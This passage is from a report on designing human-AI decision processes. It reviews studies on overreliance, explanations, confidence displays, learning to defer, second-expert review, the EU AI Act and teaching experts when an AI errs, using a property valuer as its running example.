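Having to ask gave people little protection, because they asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, or 4.5 when money was at stake. With either arrangement, people with AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, and they missed some questions they would otherwise have got right. For a valuer, "I don't know" might mean ordering a survey, which the flat with damp needs. The experiments don't show how people behave when the AI is usually right, and nobody in them was an expert. But a firm shouldn't assume that a button marked "show advice"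 will keep the valuer's judgement independent. Money helped somewhat, so having a reason to care about errors may matter more than having to ask for advice.

A firm could also show the recommendation to everyone and the explanation only on request, but people may not ask for useful explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could have revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and improved their accuracy. The valuer also has private information, so this is some evidence that an explanation could help her and that she might not ask for it.

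### The recommendation alone, or with a confidence figure

A recommendation without an explanation is quick to read and contains no persuasive prose. It can still mislead people, as when the medical students abandoned correct diagnoses without seeing any reasons. It also gives the valuer no reasoning to check, so she has to either value the flat herself or trust the answer.

A confidence figure at least shows the expert which cases to check more carefully, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment no explanation clearly did better than showing confidence. But the figure can only account for what is reflected in the AI's data. The AI could give 95% confidence for the flat with damp, even if its data don't mention the damp, and still be perfectly calibrated across all flats with similar files.

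*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these options directly. Participants answered either ten visual puzzles, in which they chose the panel that completes a pattern, or ten logic questions like those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The AI was right on six of the ten in both tasks. Each group had only 20 people. "Corrected" below means a participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

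| Task and what people saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability for each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: recommendation alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
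| Logic: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 30 out of a possible 80 AI errors, while people who read explanations corrected 13. This is limited evidence against explanations, because differences in correction across the four groups with AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and these two groups worked with different AI systems that made different errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with AI.

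On the logic questions, the language model's explanations came out best on every measure. People who read them were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. (The paper prints the same test statistic for correction and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Separate comparisons support the difference in accuracy.)

According to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the paper's first version, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", argued that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence in AI and reliance on it. The revised version concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, a conclusion that fits the data better.

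Part of the original worry still holds, because explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller study, 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

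### Can the expert check the answer more cheaply than solving the case?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that verifying has to take less work than solving the problem. This may explain why the same kind of explanation worked so well on logic and so poorly on puzzles.

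The main example is a maze. The AI's answer is that a path to the exit exists, and the explanation is a line drawn along that path. A person can check the answer in a few seconds by tracing the line to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze herself. Even an AI less accurate than she is could then be useful, because she can accept the answers that pass this check and spend her time on the rest.

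Feature weights can show a valuer that floor area added €40,000 to a flat's price and ground-floor position took off €15,000, but she has no quick way to check either number. Even correct numbers wouldn't establish that the price is fair, because they only describe how the AI reached it. If they agree with her intuitions, she may become more confident for no good reason, and if they don't, she may explain the difference away.

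Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with just a recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified results that were already known, so the pattern illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

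Even a good explanation may let an expert confirm the AI's answer but not refute it. If the line in the maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may still exist. Similarly, if the valuer finds that one of the AI's three comparable flats has a lift and hers doesn't, the AI's reason is weak, but its price may still be right.

Similar flats still come closer to passing the test than feature weights do, because she can look up the sales and compare the buildings. References to sources also come closer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers. Explanations and sources both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. The heatmaps that Senoner and colleagues gave factory workers also come close to passing the test.

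### Easy cases and hard cases

Whether people check the AI's answer also depends on how much effort checking saves them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) treats overreliance as a choice. A person can solve the task herself, verify the AI's answer, or accept it without checking, and she weighs the effort each option takes against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the task, she has no reason to use it.

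In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on the AI when the mazes were easy, but reduced it when the mazes were harder, because following an explanation then took much less work than searching the maze. Overreliance also fell more when explanations were easier to understand and when people were paid more for right answers.

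Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found nearly the opposite. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose which of five professions each person had, with an AI's prediction above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most. The researchers defined difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

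difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

where a is the share who chose the most popular answer. A biography on which everyone agrees scores 0, and one on which people guess at random scores 1. On easy biographies, those scoring below 0.25, at least 80% of people gave the same answer, and highlights made participants less likely to accept a wrong prediction. The benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies highlights may have made overreliance worse.

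Much of the conflict arises because "difficult" can describe two kinds of task. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but the answer is easy to check once someone has traced the path. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but fits two professions, and highlighting the words "patients" and "research" doesn't show which is right. The valuer meets both kinds of difficulty. If an 80-page lease contains one clause that halves the flat's value, an explanation that quotes the clause saves her an hour. If the damp could come from either a leaking gutter or a failed foundation, highlighting parts of the surveyor's note won't help her decide.

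The results for easy cases are harder to reconcile. On a cost-benefit view, explanations should add little when people could easily find the answer themselves, and Zhang and colleagues had expected the same. They suggest that people who already know the answer can see that the highlighted words don't support the AI's answer. Their evidence isn't very strong, because the interaction with difficulty was significant for agreement with wrong predictions (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118).

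### A model in which explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations could also affect how hard the valuer thinks. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt modelled this mathematically in *Beyond the Black Box*. Their model predicts that better explanations reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

In the model, the AI is sometimes reliable and sometimes guessing, and the expert can't tell which. An explanation gives her a hint, either reassuring or worrying. The level of explainability is the probability that the hint is correct, from 50% (useless) to 100%. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule and then decides whether to think further. Thinking takes effort, so she does it only if she isn't sure enough.

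To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose half of all flats are overpriced. The AI is always right on 60% of flats and guesses on the other 40%, so it is right 80% of the time. The valuer stops thinking once she is 90% sure.

Without an explanation, the expert is 80% sure after seeing the AI's output, so she thinks until she reaches 90%. If the hints are correct 60% of the time, a reassuring one makes her 85% sure and a worrying one leaves her 75% sure. In both cases she still thinks until she reaches 90%, so her accuracy doesn't change, but on average she has less thinking to do. If the hints are correct 90% of the time, a reassuring one makes her 97% sure, so she follows the AI at once. A worrying one leaves her 57% sure, and she works through the case.

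| | No explanation | Hints correct 60% of the time | Hints correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 93.8% |
| Follows wrong advice | 8.75% | 8.75% | 4.5% |
| Rejects right advice | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.7% |
| Mental effort (no explanation = 100) | 100 | 96 | 86 |

Underreliance rises because some worrying hints are about advice that is correct. The valuer starts those cases with little trust in the AI and sometimes reasons her way to the wrong answer.

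Effort falls in this example, but *Beyond the Black Box* finds that it can rise when the expert is short of time, the task is complex and she doubts the AI. A hurried valuer would normally follow an AI she doubts after very little thought. If an explanation shows that the AI is probably guessing, she has to value the flat almost from scratch.

These conclusions depend on the assumptions that explanations are correct about the AI's reliability more often than not, and that the expert gives them exactly the weight they deserve. Suppose instead that every explanation is reassuring, as a fluent rationale might be, while the valuer believes that explanations are correct 90% of the time. She would always be 97% sure that the AI was right and never think further. Her accuracy would fall from 90% to the AI's 80%, and all her errors would come from following wrong advice.

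Experiments suggest that many real explanations are closer to this second case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the explanations had helped people spot the AI's errors, people should have overridden wrong advice more often. Before relying on the model's prediction, a firm could check whether its explanations look different when the AI is wrong.

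### Pointing to what deserves attention

An AI can also direct the expert's effort without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it told them only that a moment was critical (an attention signal). They also played games without help.

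Players chose better moves with either signal than without help, and action signals improved the immediate move most. But after an action signal, players took longer over the following moves and made more mistakes in them, whereas after an attention signal they played those moves better. Strong players gained over 70% as much from attention signals as from action signals, while weaker players gained less.

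The later mistakes may result partly from how chess works. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move for a strong program depends on equally strong moves afterwards, which a person may not find. A doctor who follows a recommended first treatment could face the same problem if she doesn't understand the plan behind it. The problem is less of a risk for the valuer, because the next flat doesn't depend on the last one. The chess AI was also almost always right, so the study shows a downside of relying on good advice, but not whether attention signals help people catch bad advice.

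For the valuer, an attention signal might be a note that the asking price is unusually low for the street. The note would give her a reason to look for a defect without giving her an answer to defer to. This approach depends on the AI detecting something unusual. If a damp flat had a normal asking price and the AI's data had no field for damp, the AI would have nothing to flag, and she might inspect the flat less carefully because it wasn't flagged.

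A firm could also have the AI divide a case into smaller questions for the expert to answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered such questions without seeing the AI's answers didn't show the pattern of overreliance found among people who saw its two most likely answers. Another compromise is to show full recommendations only some of the time. RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) describes research on recruitment in which people made the best decisions when the AI gave recommendations only if they were uncertain or had made a mistake.

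### What an explanation adds to what the expert knows

A firm can estimate whether an explanation is worth showing before the valuer sees it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) take the method for estimating what an AI's output adds to an expert's judgement and apply it to explanations. They calculate how much the best result anyone could get from the decisions she makes without the explanation would improve if the explanation were used as well.

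Suppose the firm can predict whether flats are overpriced with 80% accuracy from the valuer's decisions alone, 81% if it also uses the AI's explanations, and 90% if it uses everything in the file as well. The explanations add one percentage point, and the rest of the file adds another nine. The firm would probably gain more by finding out what she is missing in the file.

The framework also implies that an explanation has no value to a perfect reasoner who already has the case file and the AI's output, because the system computed the explanation from those two things. An explanation can therefore only help people use information they already had but failed to use. In the example of the flat with damp, an explanation computed from the AI's data can't mention the damp, and at best it reminds the valuer that the AI left it out. A fixed note that the system has no data on a flat's condition might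 do that just as well.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier studies. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on reviews, the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already contained, with one exception on the book reviews. The method would have predicted the study's disappointing result. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people judged poorly on their own and had more to gain. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the improvement therefore can't have come from the information in the highlights. People may have followed the AI more because its advice came with something that looked like a reason.

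The framework also supports a fair objection to Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's answer. An explanation that doesn't allow this can still help the valuer by showing that the AI is unreliable on old buildings, which prompts her to rely on what she saw during her visit. Fok and Weld's test is still more practical, because a manager can apply it by trying to check a few explanations, while estimating added value requires a set of past decisions with known outcomes.

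### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the law limits some firms' choice of what to show. The main duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A bank that used AI to assess a mortgage applicant's creditworthiness would be covered, but property valuation as such is not on the Act's high-risk list.

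Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that describe its accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles requires a bar chart or a written rationale for each case, and an explanation that made staff accept more wrong advice would fit poorly with Article 14.

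Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the person affected by a decision, such as a refused borrower, a right to an explanation. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the borrower considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the bank to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank can prepare that explanation afterwards, so the right doesn't imply that the loan officer should see one while deciding.

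The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a firm would need to check separately when that article applies.

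## Dividing cases between people and AI

So far, the expert has weighed the AI's advice on every case, and the firm could only change what she saw. A firm can instead adopt hybrid decision-making, a fixed rule for which cases the AI decides, which a person decides, and how to settle disagreements. Under most such rules, the expert no longer has to decide whether to trust the AI on each flat, so a persuasive explanation has fewer chances to mislead her.

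Some evidence supports dividing the work. In the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed larger gains over people alone than other experiments did, and better results relative to whichever of the two performed better alone. Like the synthesis's finding on explanations, this is only a correlation. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a more direct result from a study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with the information they already had. Unless someone could correct those mistakes, the best policy was to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

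### The AI decides some cases and passes on the rest

Computer scientists call this design learning to defer. For each flat, the system estimates the chance that the AI is right and the chance that the valuer would be right. The AI decides if its own chance is higher, and otherwise the flat goes to her. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule makes the fewest errors on average. In symbols, the system passes on a case when

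P(expert right | x) ≥ P(AI right | x),

where x is everything the system knows about the case.

A simpler rule would give the valuer every flat for which the AI's confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 80%. But this only makes sense if the valuer is about equally good at every kind of flat. In the following invented example, the firm has 100 flats of each kind and the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

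| Kind of flat | AI's confidence and accuracy | Valuer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New district with few past sales | 70% | 60% |
| Old building, ground floor | 85% | 95% |

With a threshold of 80%, the valuer gets the flats in the new district and the AI keeps the old ground-floor flats. They get 60 + 85 = 145 of the 200 right, fewer than the 155 that either would get right alone. If the firm instead gives each group to whichever of them is more accurate on it, the assignment is reversed and they get 70 + 95 = 165 right. The AI was less sure about the flats in the new district, but it was still more accurate on them than the valuer. If her time is expensive, the firm can send her only the flats where her accuracy exceeds the AI's by some margin. With several valuers, the best rule is still to follow whoever is most likely to be right, as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows.

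To build such a system, the firm needs records of past flats that include the file, the true status and the valuer's answer. It doesn't need a record of what she noticed. If she often catches damp in old ground-floor flats, the system can learn that she does well on them, even though the file has no field for damp. But it can only learn from patterns in the file. If a flat in a new block has a leaking pipe, the AI will probably keep the case, so nobody will visit.

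Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the AI and the deferral rule together. In their example, an expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI is too simple to learn both groups. If the developers train the AI on all the cases, it may do badly on both groups, but if they take the expert into account, they can leave the larger group to her and train the AI to do well on the smaller one.

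A system can also go wrong when the expert's accuracy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule based on their average accuracy would send them too many cases late in the morning and too few early on. The paper's system instead adjusts to the expert's recent record. It outperformed the standard method on three tasks, though the tests used simulated experts.

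Once the system is running, the firm sees the valuer's answers only for the flats it passes to her. If she gets better at valuing the others, the records won't show it. The firm could check for this by sending her a small random sample of the flats the AI would normally keep. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further problems that the standard theory leaves out, such as missing expert answers and unavailable experts. It also warns that error rates may differ between groups of people and that responsibility can become unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

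### Separate judgements and a second expert

In this design, the valuer and the AI judge each flat separately. If they agree, the firm accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second valuer judges the flat without AI advice, and her answer is final. The firm can start without past records, but it needs them to find out whether the design works.

In Task A, the expert and the AI agree on 650 of 1,000 cases and are right on 600 of them. If a second expert decides the other 350 cases and is right on 70% of them, she adds 245 right answers, and accuracy reaches 84.5%. The AI is right on 180 of those 350 cases, so she has to be right on more than 51.4% of them for this design to beat the AI alone. The firm pays for 1,350 expert judgements instead of 1,000.

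Experts who are right 77% of the time overall may still fall short of the 51.4% break-even on disagreements, because these are the hard cases. The first expert is right on only 49% of them. A second expert with the same training may make the same mistakes. Suppose she repeats the first expert's answer in 80% of disagreements, whether that answer is right or wrong. She would be right on 136 of the 170 cases the first expert got right and 36 of the 180 the first expert got wrong. That is 49.1% of the disagreements, so the firm would do better with the AI alone. She helps only if she repeats her colleague's right answers more often than the wrong ones.

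Whether a second expert is worth adding also depends on how well the first expert would do with the AI's advice. In the earlier worked example, one expert who saw the advice without explanations was right on 245 of the same 350 cases, or 70%. A second expert who is also right on 70% would add cost without improving accuracy. With the persuasive explanations, the first expert was right on only 196 cases, or 56%, so the same second expert would improve accuracy.

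### Is separate judgement better than advice?

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond AI advice* that using AI as an adviser wastes much of what people and AI could achieve together, because people are poor at telling good advice from bad. They reanalysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI.

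These pairs did better than people with AI advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the difference could easily be due to chance. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but 1,983 of the 3,220 cases were predictions of rearrest, and a plain average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

Four of the data sets also had versions in which people saw explanations, 16 in total. Separate judgement was more accurate in 11 of these comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. In three of the 11, people saw an explanation without the AI's answer, so those comparisons are little evidence about explained advice. The three in which separate judgement was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where people without AI were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgement was little better than chance.

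The gains came from how each method settled disagreements.

| When person and AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Person with advice ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People with advice had a correct adoption rate of 34% and a wrong adoption rate of 20%, so their main problem was underreliance. A second person, judging separately, backed the AI far more often when it was right. But she also backed it in 53% of the cases where it was wrong and the first person was right, because whatever misled the AI often misled her too. Judging separately therefore protects people from persuasion, but not from mistakes they would have made anyway.

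This is a significant limit for a firm worried about overreliance. With the rates in the table, Task A would reach 79.7% with advice and 80.8% with a second expert, a gain of about one point for 350 extra judgements. In Task B the gain would be 6 points, from 81.7% to 87.7%, but the AI alone would score 92%. The advantage of a second expert in this study therefore depends largely on the AI being right in most disagreements, and it isn't when complementarity is high. The advantage could be larger in a firm whose experts accept nearly all of the AI's advice.

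Nobody in these data sets worked as a second judge. A valuer who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree might look more carefully, or she might try to guess which answer was the AI's and side with it. The firm could reduce this risk by mixing some undisputed flats into her queue.

The second judge's skill also matters. Compared with giving the first person AI advice, adding a strong second judge raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was, while adding a weak one lowered it by 1 to 3.3 points. Firms have few outstanding experts, so it makes sense to save them for disagreements.

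In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the same group (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) show mathematically that the design has the best chance of beating both the AI and a majority vote of three people when people and AI are about equally accurate and don't often make the same errors. It can't beat both if people's answers closely match each other's and the AI's. Across six data sets, it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a vote of three people and was up to 10 points more accurate. A firm that already uses panels of three could therefore save labour with this design, while one that uses a single valuer would need more labour.

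### A statistical rule that combines both answers

Instead of asking a second expert, the firm can calculate an answer from the two it already has. The valuer and the AI each give a probability that the flat is overpriced, and a formula turns them into a combined probability. A common choice is logistic regression:

log-odds(combined) = a + b × log-odds(valuer) + c × log-odds(AI),

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The firm chooses a, b and c to fit past cases with known outcomes. If the valuer is overconfident, b will tend to come out smaller. If her evidence largely repeats the AI's, the fitted weights will take that into account, so the rule can avoid the double counting that people fall into.

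Averaging and following the more confident party both did badly in the earlier example of 225 flats. A logistic regression fitted to those flats would learn the better rule, which is to call a flat overpriced only if the valuer and the AI both put the chance of that at 90%.

To do better than the AI alone, though, the rule needs more than yes-or-no answers. If it had only those in Task A, and the errors were spread evenly between yes and no, it would always follow the AI and score the AI's 78%. It also needs the parties' confidence or other information about the case, such as the type of building or whether the valuer recorded damp.

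Estimating the weights requires many past cases that a valuer and the AI judged separately, and a complicated rule can fit chance patterns in a small sample. The weights also go out of date when the firm replaces its AI or its valuers change. Berger and colleagues prefer a vote because it has no weights to estimate. A valuer who learns that the formula discounts her opinion may also start to exaggerate, for example by reporting 95% when she believes 75%.

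*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates how much a good rule could improve accuracy in a fact-checking experiment. People who saw the AI's probability that a statement was true classified about 73.3% of statements correctly. The best rule fitted to the people's answers and the AI's probabilities scored 75.3%. Letting the AI decide when it was confident and people decide the rest scored 74.9%, without needing a formula to combine their answers.

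### The expert decides what to delegate

The expert can also choose which cases to hand over, as the estate agents did in the experiments on delegation. She looks at each flat, decides whether she or the AI is more likely to value it accurately, and values only the flats she keeps. If she notices something that isn't in the file, such as damp, she can keep the flat for that reason. This approach fails if she misjudges either her own ability or the AI's.

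*On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024) tested whether information could help people choose which cases to delegate to an AI. Its 240 online participants classified whether each of 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. They first chose which cases to delegate and then classified all 12 themselves, so delegating didn't save them any work. They earned a bonus for each case they delegated that the AI got right, and for each case they kept and got right themselves.

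One group got no extra information, a second could see how income varied with features such as occupation, a third could see how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, and a fourth could see both. Team accuracy below is based on the AI's answers on delegated cases and the participants' answers on the rest.

| Information | Team accuracy, compared with no information | Mental effort, compared with no information (five-point scale) |
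|---|---|---|
| About incomes | +1.7 points | +0.11 |
| About the AI's accuracy | +2.5 points | +0.24 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.29 |

Only the group with both kinds of information did significantly better than the group with none, and it also did significantly better than either group with one kind. This makes sense, because delegating well requires comparing the AI's accuracy with one's own. Learning that the AI is right on 75% of teachers doesn't help someone who has no idea how well she can judge teachers' incomes herself. Mental effort also increased most clearly with both kinds of information, though this evidently didn't cancel out the benefit.

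Participants also rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case. The team's decision was right less often where they rated themselves more highly, and more often where they rated the AI more highly. They had little skill at the task (participants in a pre-test scored 57%), so their confidence in themselves was often misplaced. A valuer, who already knows a lot about flats, may benefit more from seeing the AI's accuracy on each kind of flat alongside her own. The firm can calculate both from its past cases. It could also train her to recognise cases where the AI fails.

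### Choosing a design from experimental data

Testing every possible division of cases would take a separate experiment for each. Agarwal and colleagues show how a firm can instead use one experiment to predict the results of many divisions. The firm shows people the AI's calibrated probability x that a statement is true, and measures V(x), the share of statements they classify correctly at each x. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The firm should give people the cases where V(x) is higher than this and automate the others.

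In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with help from GPT-4o. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, it could only guess, but people, who unlike the AI could search the web, were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied it. The researchers used these results to design rules for the second stage, in which 2,000 new people each judged eight statements under each of five designs. Times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

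| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI help | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability on every case | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three broad probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
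| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% | 0 seconds |

Dividing the cases was more accurate than giving people advice on every case and took less than half as much of their time. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made no clear difference. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This wasn't quite true, because people without help did better than predicted. They probably did better because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people, so, again, the cases left for people tend to be the hard ones.

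A firm shouldn't copy the thresholds of 33% and 69%, which come from laypeople checking facts with one particular AI. The rule also sorts cases only by the AI's probability, while the valuer's advantage may depend much more on the type of building. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a firm can estimate V separately for different kinds of cases or experts, which would bring the method closer to learning to defer. In their experiment, adapting the rule to different participants added little accuracy, but a firm with specialists in different kinds of property might gain more.

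The best division also changes as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming that people would respond to any given probability as before. The AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements. The best division would raise this to 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of cases. If people decided every case while seeing the AI's probability, they would be right on 83.0%. A firm that upgrades its AI should recalculate the division, or it may keep paying for human decisions that lower accuracy.

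### Comparing the designs

The designs differ in how much expert time they use and in who can be held responsible for a mistake, so accuracy alone may not be enough to choose between them.

| Design | Accuracy depends on | Expert labour | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | Predicting from the file where the expert is better | Only the cases passed on | Nobody has looked at the AI's cases | Immediate for the AI's cases |
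| Second expert | How well she judges disagreements | Every case, plus a second judgement on disagreements (350 in Task A) | At least one expert supports every final answer | Slow when they disagree |
| Statistical rule | Enough past cases, and more than yes-or-no answers | One judgement on every case | The formula can overrule the expert | As fast as the expert |
| Delegation by the expert | How well she knows her own strengths and the AI's | A look at every case, and a full judgement on those she keeps | She answers for the choice, but may not have seen the AI's answer | Fast if she can choose quickly |

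For flats where damp might matter, a second expert is probably the safest choice if the firm already sends someone to every flat. A valuer who smells damp will disagree with an AI that has priced the flat as sound, and a second visit can confirm the damp. If that is too expensive, learning to defer can concentrate visits on the kinds of flats where valuers have found problems before, though it will miss some unusual ones. Letting the valuer choose what to delegate works poorly if she has to choose before the visit, because she won't yet know about the damp.

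Accountability may rule out some designs, even accurate ones. A bank that must explain to a borrower why it refused a mortgage might struggle to defend a decision that a formula made against the loan officer's judgement. If the law requires human oversight, someone must also be able to override the AI in practice, including on cases that nobody would normally look at.

### When the AI should decide alone

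In Task B, simple automation is the best choice for accuracy, because even a perfect division would add only 2 points to the AI's 92%. The expert and the AI disagree on 200 cases, and the AI is right on 180 of them, so a second expert would have to be right on more than 90% of the disagreements to improve on the AI. Experts in Task B are right on only 76% of all cases. Learning to defer could gain at most the 20 cases that only the expert gets right, and it would lower accuracy if it sent the expert more cases that only the AI gets right than cases that only the expert gets right. Task B resembles the automation region in Kong and colleagues' model, where the AI alone does better than an expert with its advice. Amin and colleagues find the same kind of region in their model.

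The case for automation is weaker if errors in those 20 cases cost much more than other errors. Suppose an ordinary pricing error costs the firm €2,000, but the 20 flats have failing foundations and missing one costs €100,000. The AI's 80 errors would cost 20 × €100,000 + 60 × €2,000 = €2.12 million. If the firm could identify a group of 100 flats that included all 20, it could have valuers inspect just those. This would avoid up to €2 million in losses. Even if the valuers got all the other 80 wrong, the extra errors would cost at most €160,000.

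## Teaching experts when the AI is wrong

A firm can teach the valuer which flats the AI tends to get wrong, instead of changing the display or dividing the cases. She may not learn this from a better display. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays led people to follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

Machine teaching means choosing examples or rules that teach a learner quickly. Here the learner is usually the expert, and an algorithm picks a few past cases that show her where the AI fails. People also use the term for the reverse, in which experts teach the machine, for example by correcting its answers or writing rules for unusual cases.

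### From past cases to a lesson

The firm starts with the records from its four-group count. An algorithm then searches them for regions, groups of similar flats where the valuer should usually overrule the AI or usually follow it. It measures similarity by turning each file into a list of numbers, so that similar flats get similar numbers.

A region is worth teaching if it contains enough flats to matter, one piece of advice suits nearly all of them, and the valuer currently makes the wrong choice there. If she already ignores the AI on converted barns, she doesn't need to be taught to.

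Next, the algorithm chooses a few examples or rules that show these regions. The valuer judges each example herself, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and reads or writes down the lesson. Finally, the firm tests her on new flats without feedback.

To choose the examples, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, use a simple model of the learner. When she meets a new case, she recalls any teaching examples that are similar enough and does what would have worked in those. If none is similar, she falls back on her old habits. The algorithm adds one example at a time, always picking the one that would most reduce this learner's errors. They prove that

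errors after teaching ≤ 0.63 × errors with the best possible examples + 0.37 × errors without teaching.

If the valuer would be wrong on 20% of flats without teaching and on 10% after seeing the best possible examples, she would be wrong on at most about 13.7% after seeing the examples the algorithm chooses. This holds only if she learns as the model assumes and the same decision is right for every case in a region. Real kinds of flat rarely meet the second condition.

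### What one lesson is worth in Task A

In Task A, persuasive explanations lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 79.6%. Suppose renovated flats make up 85 of the 170 cases that only the expert gets right, perhaps because the AI's data include the year of construction but not the new wiring. They make up 20 of the 180 cases that only the AI gets right. The firm teaches the expert to follow the AI in only 10% of disagreements about renovated flats.

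| Disagreements about renovated flats | Cases | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
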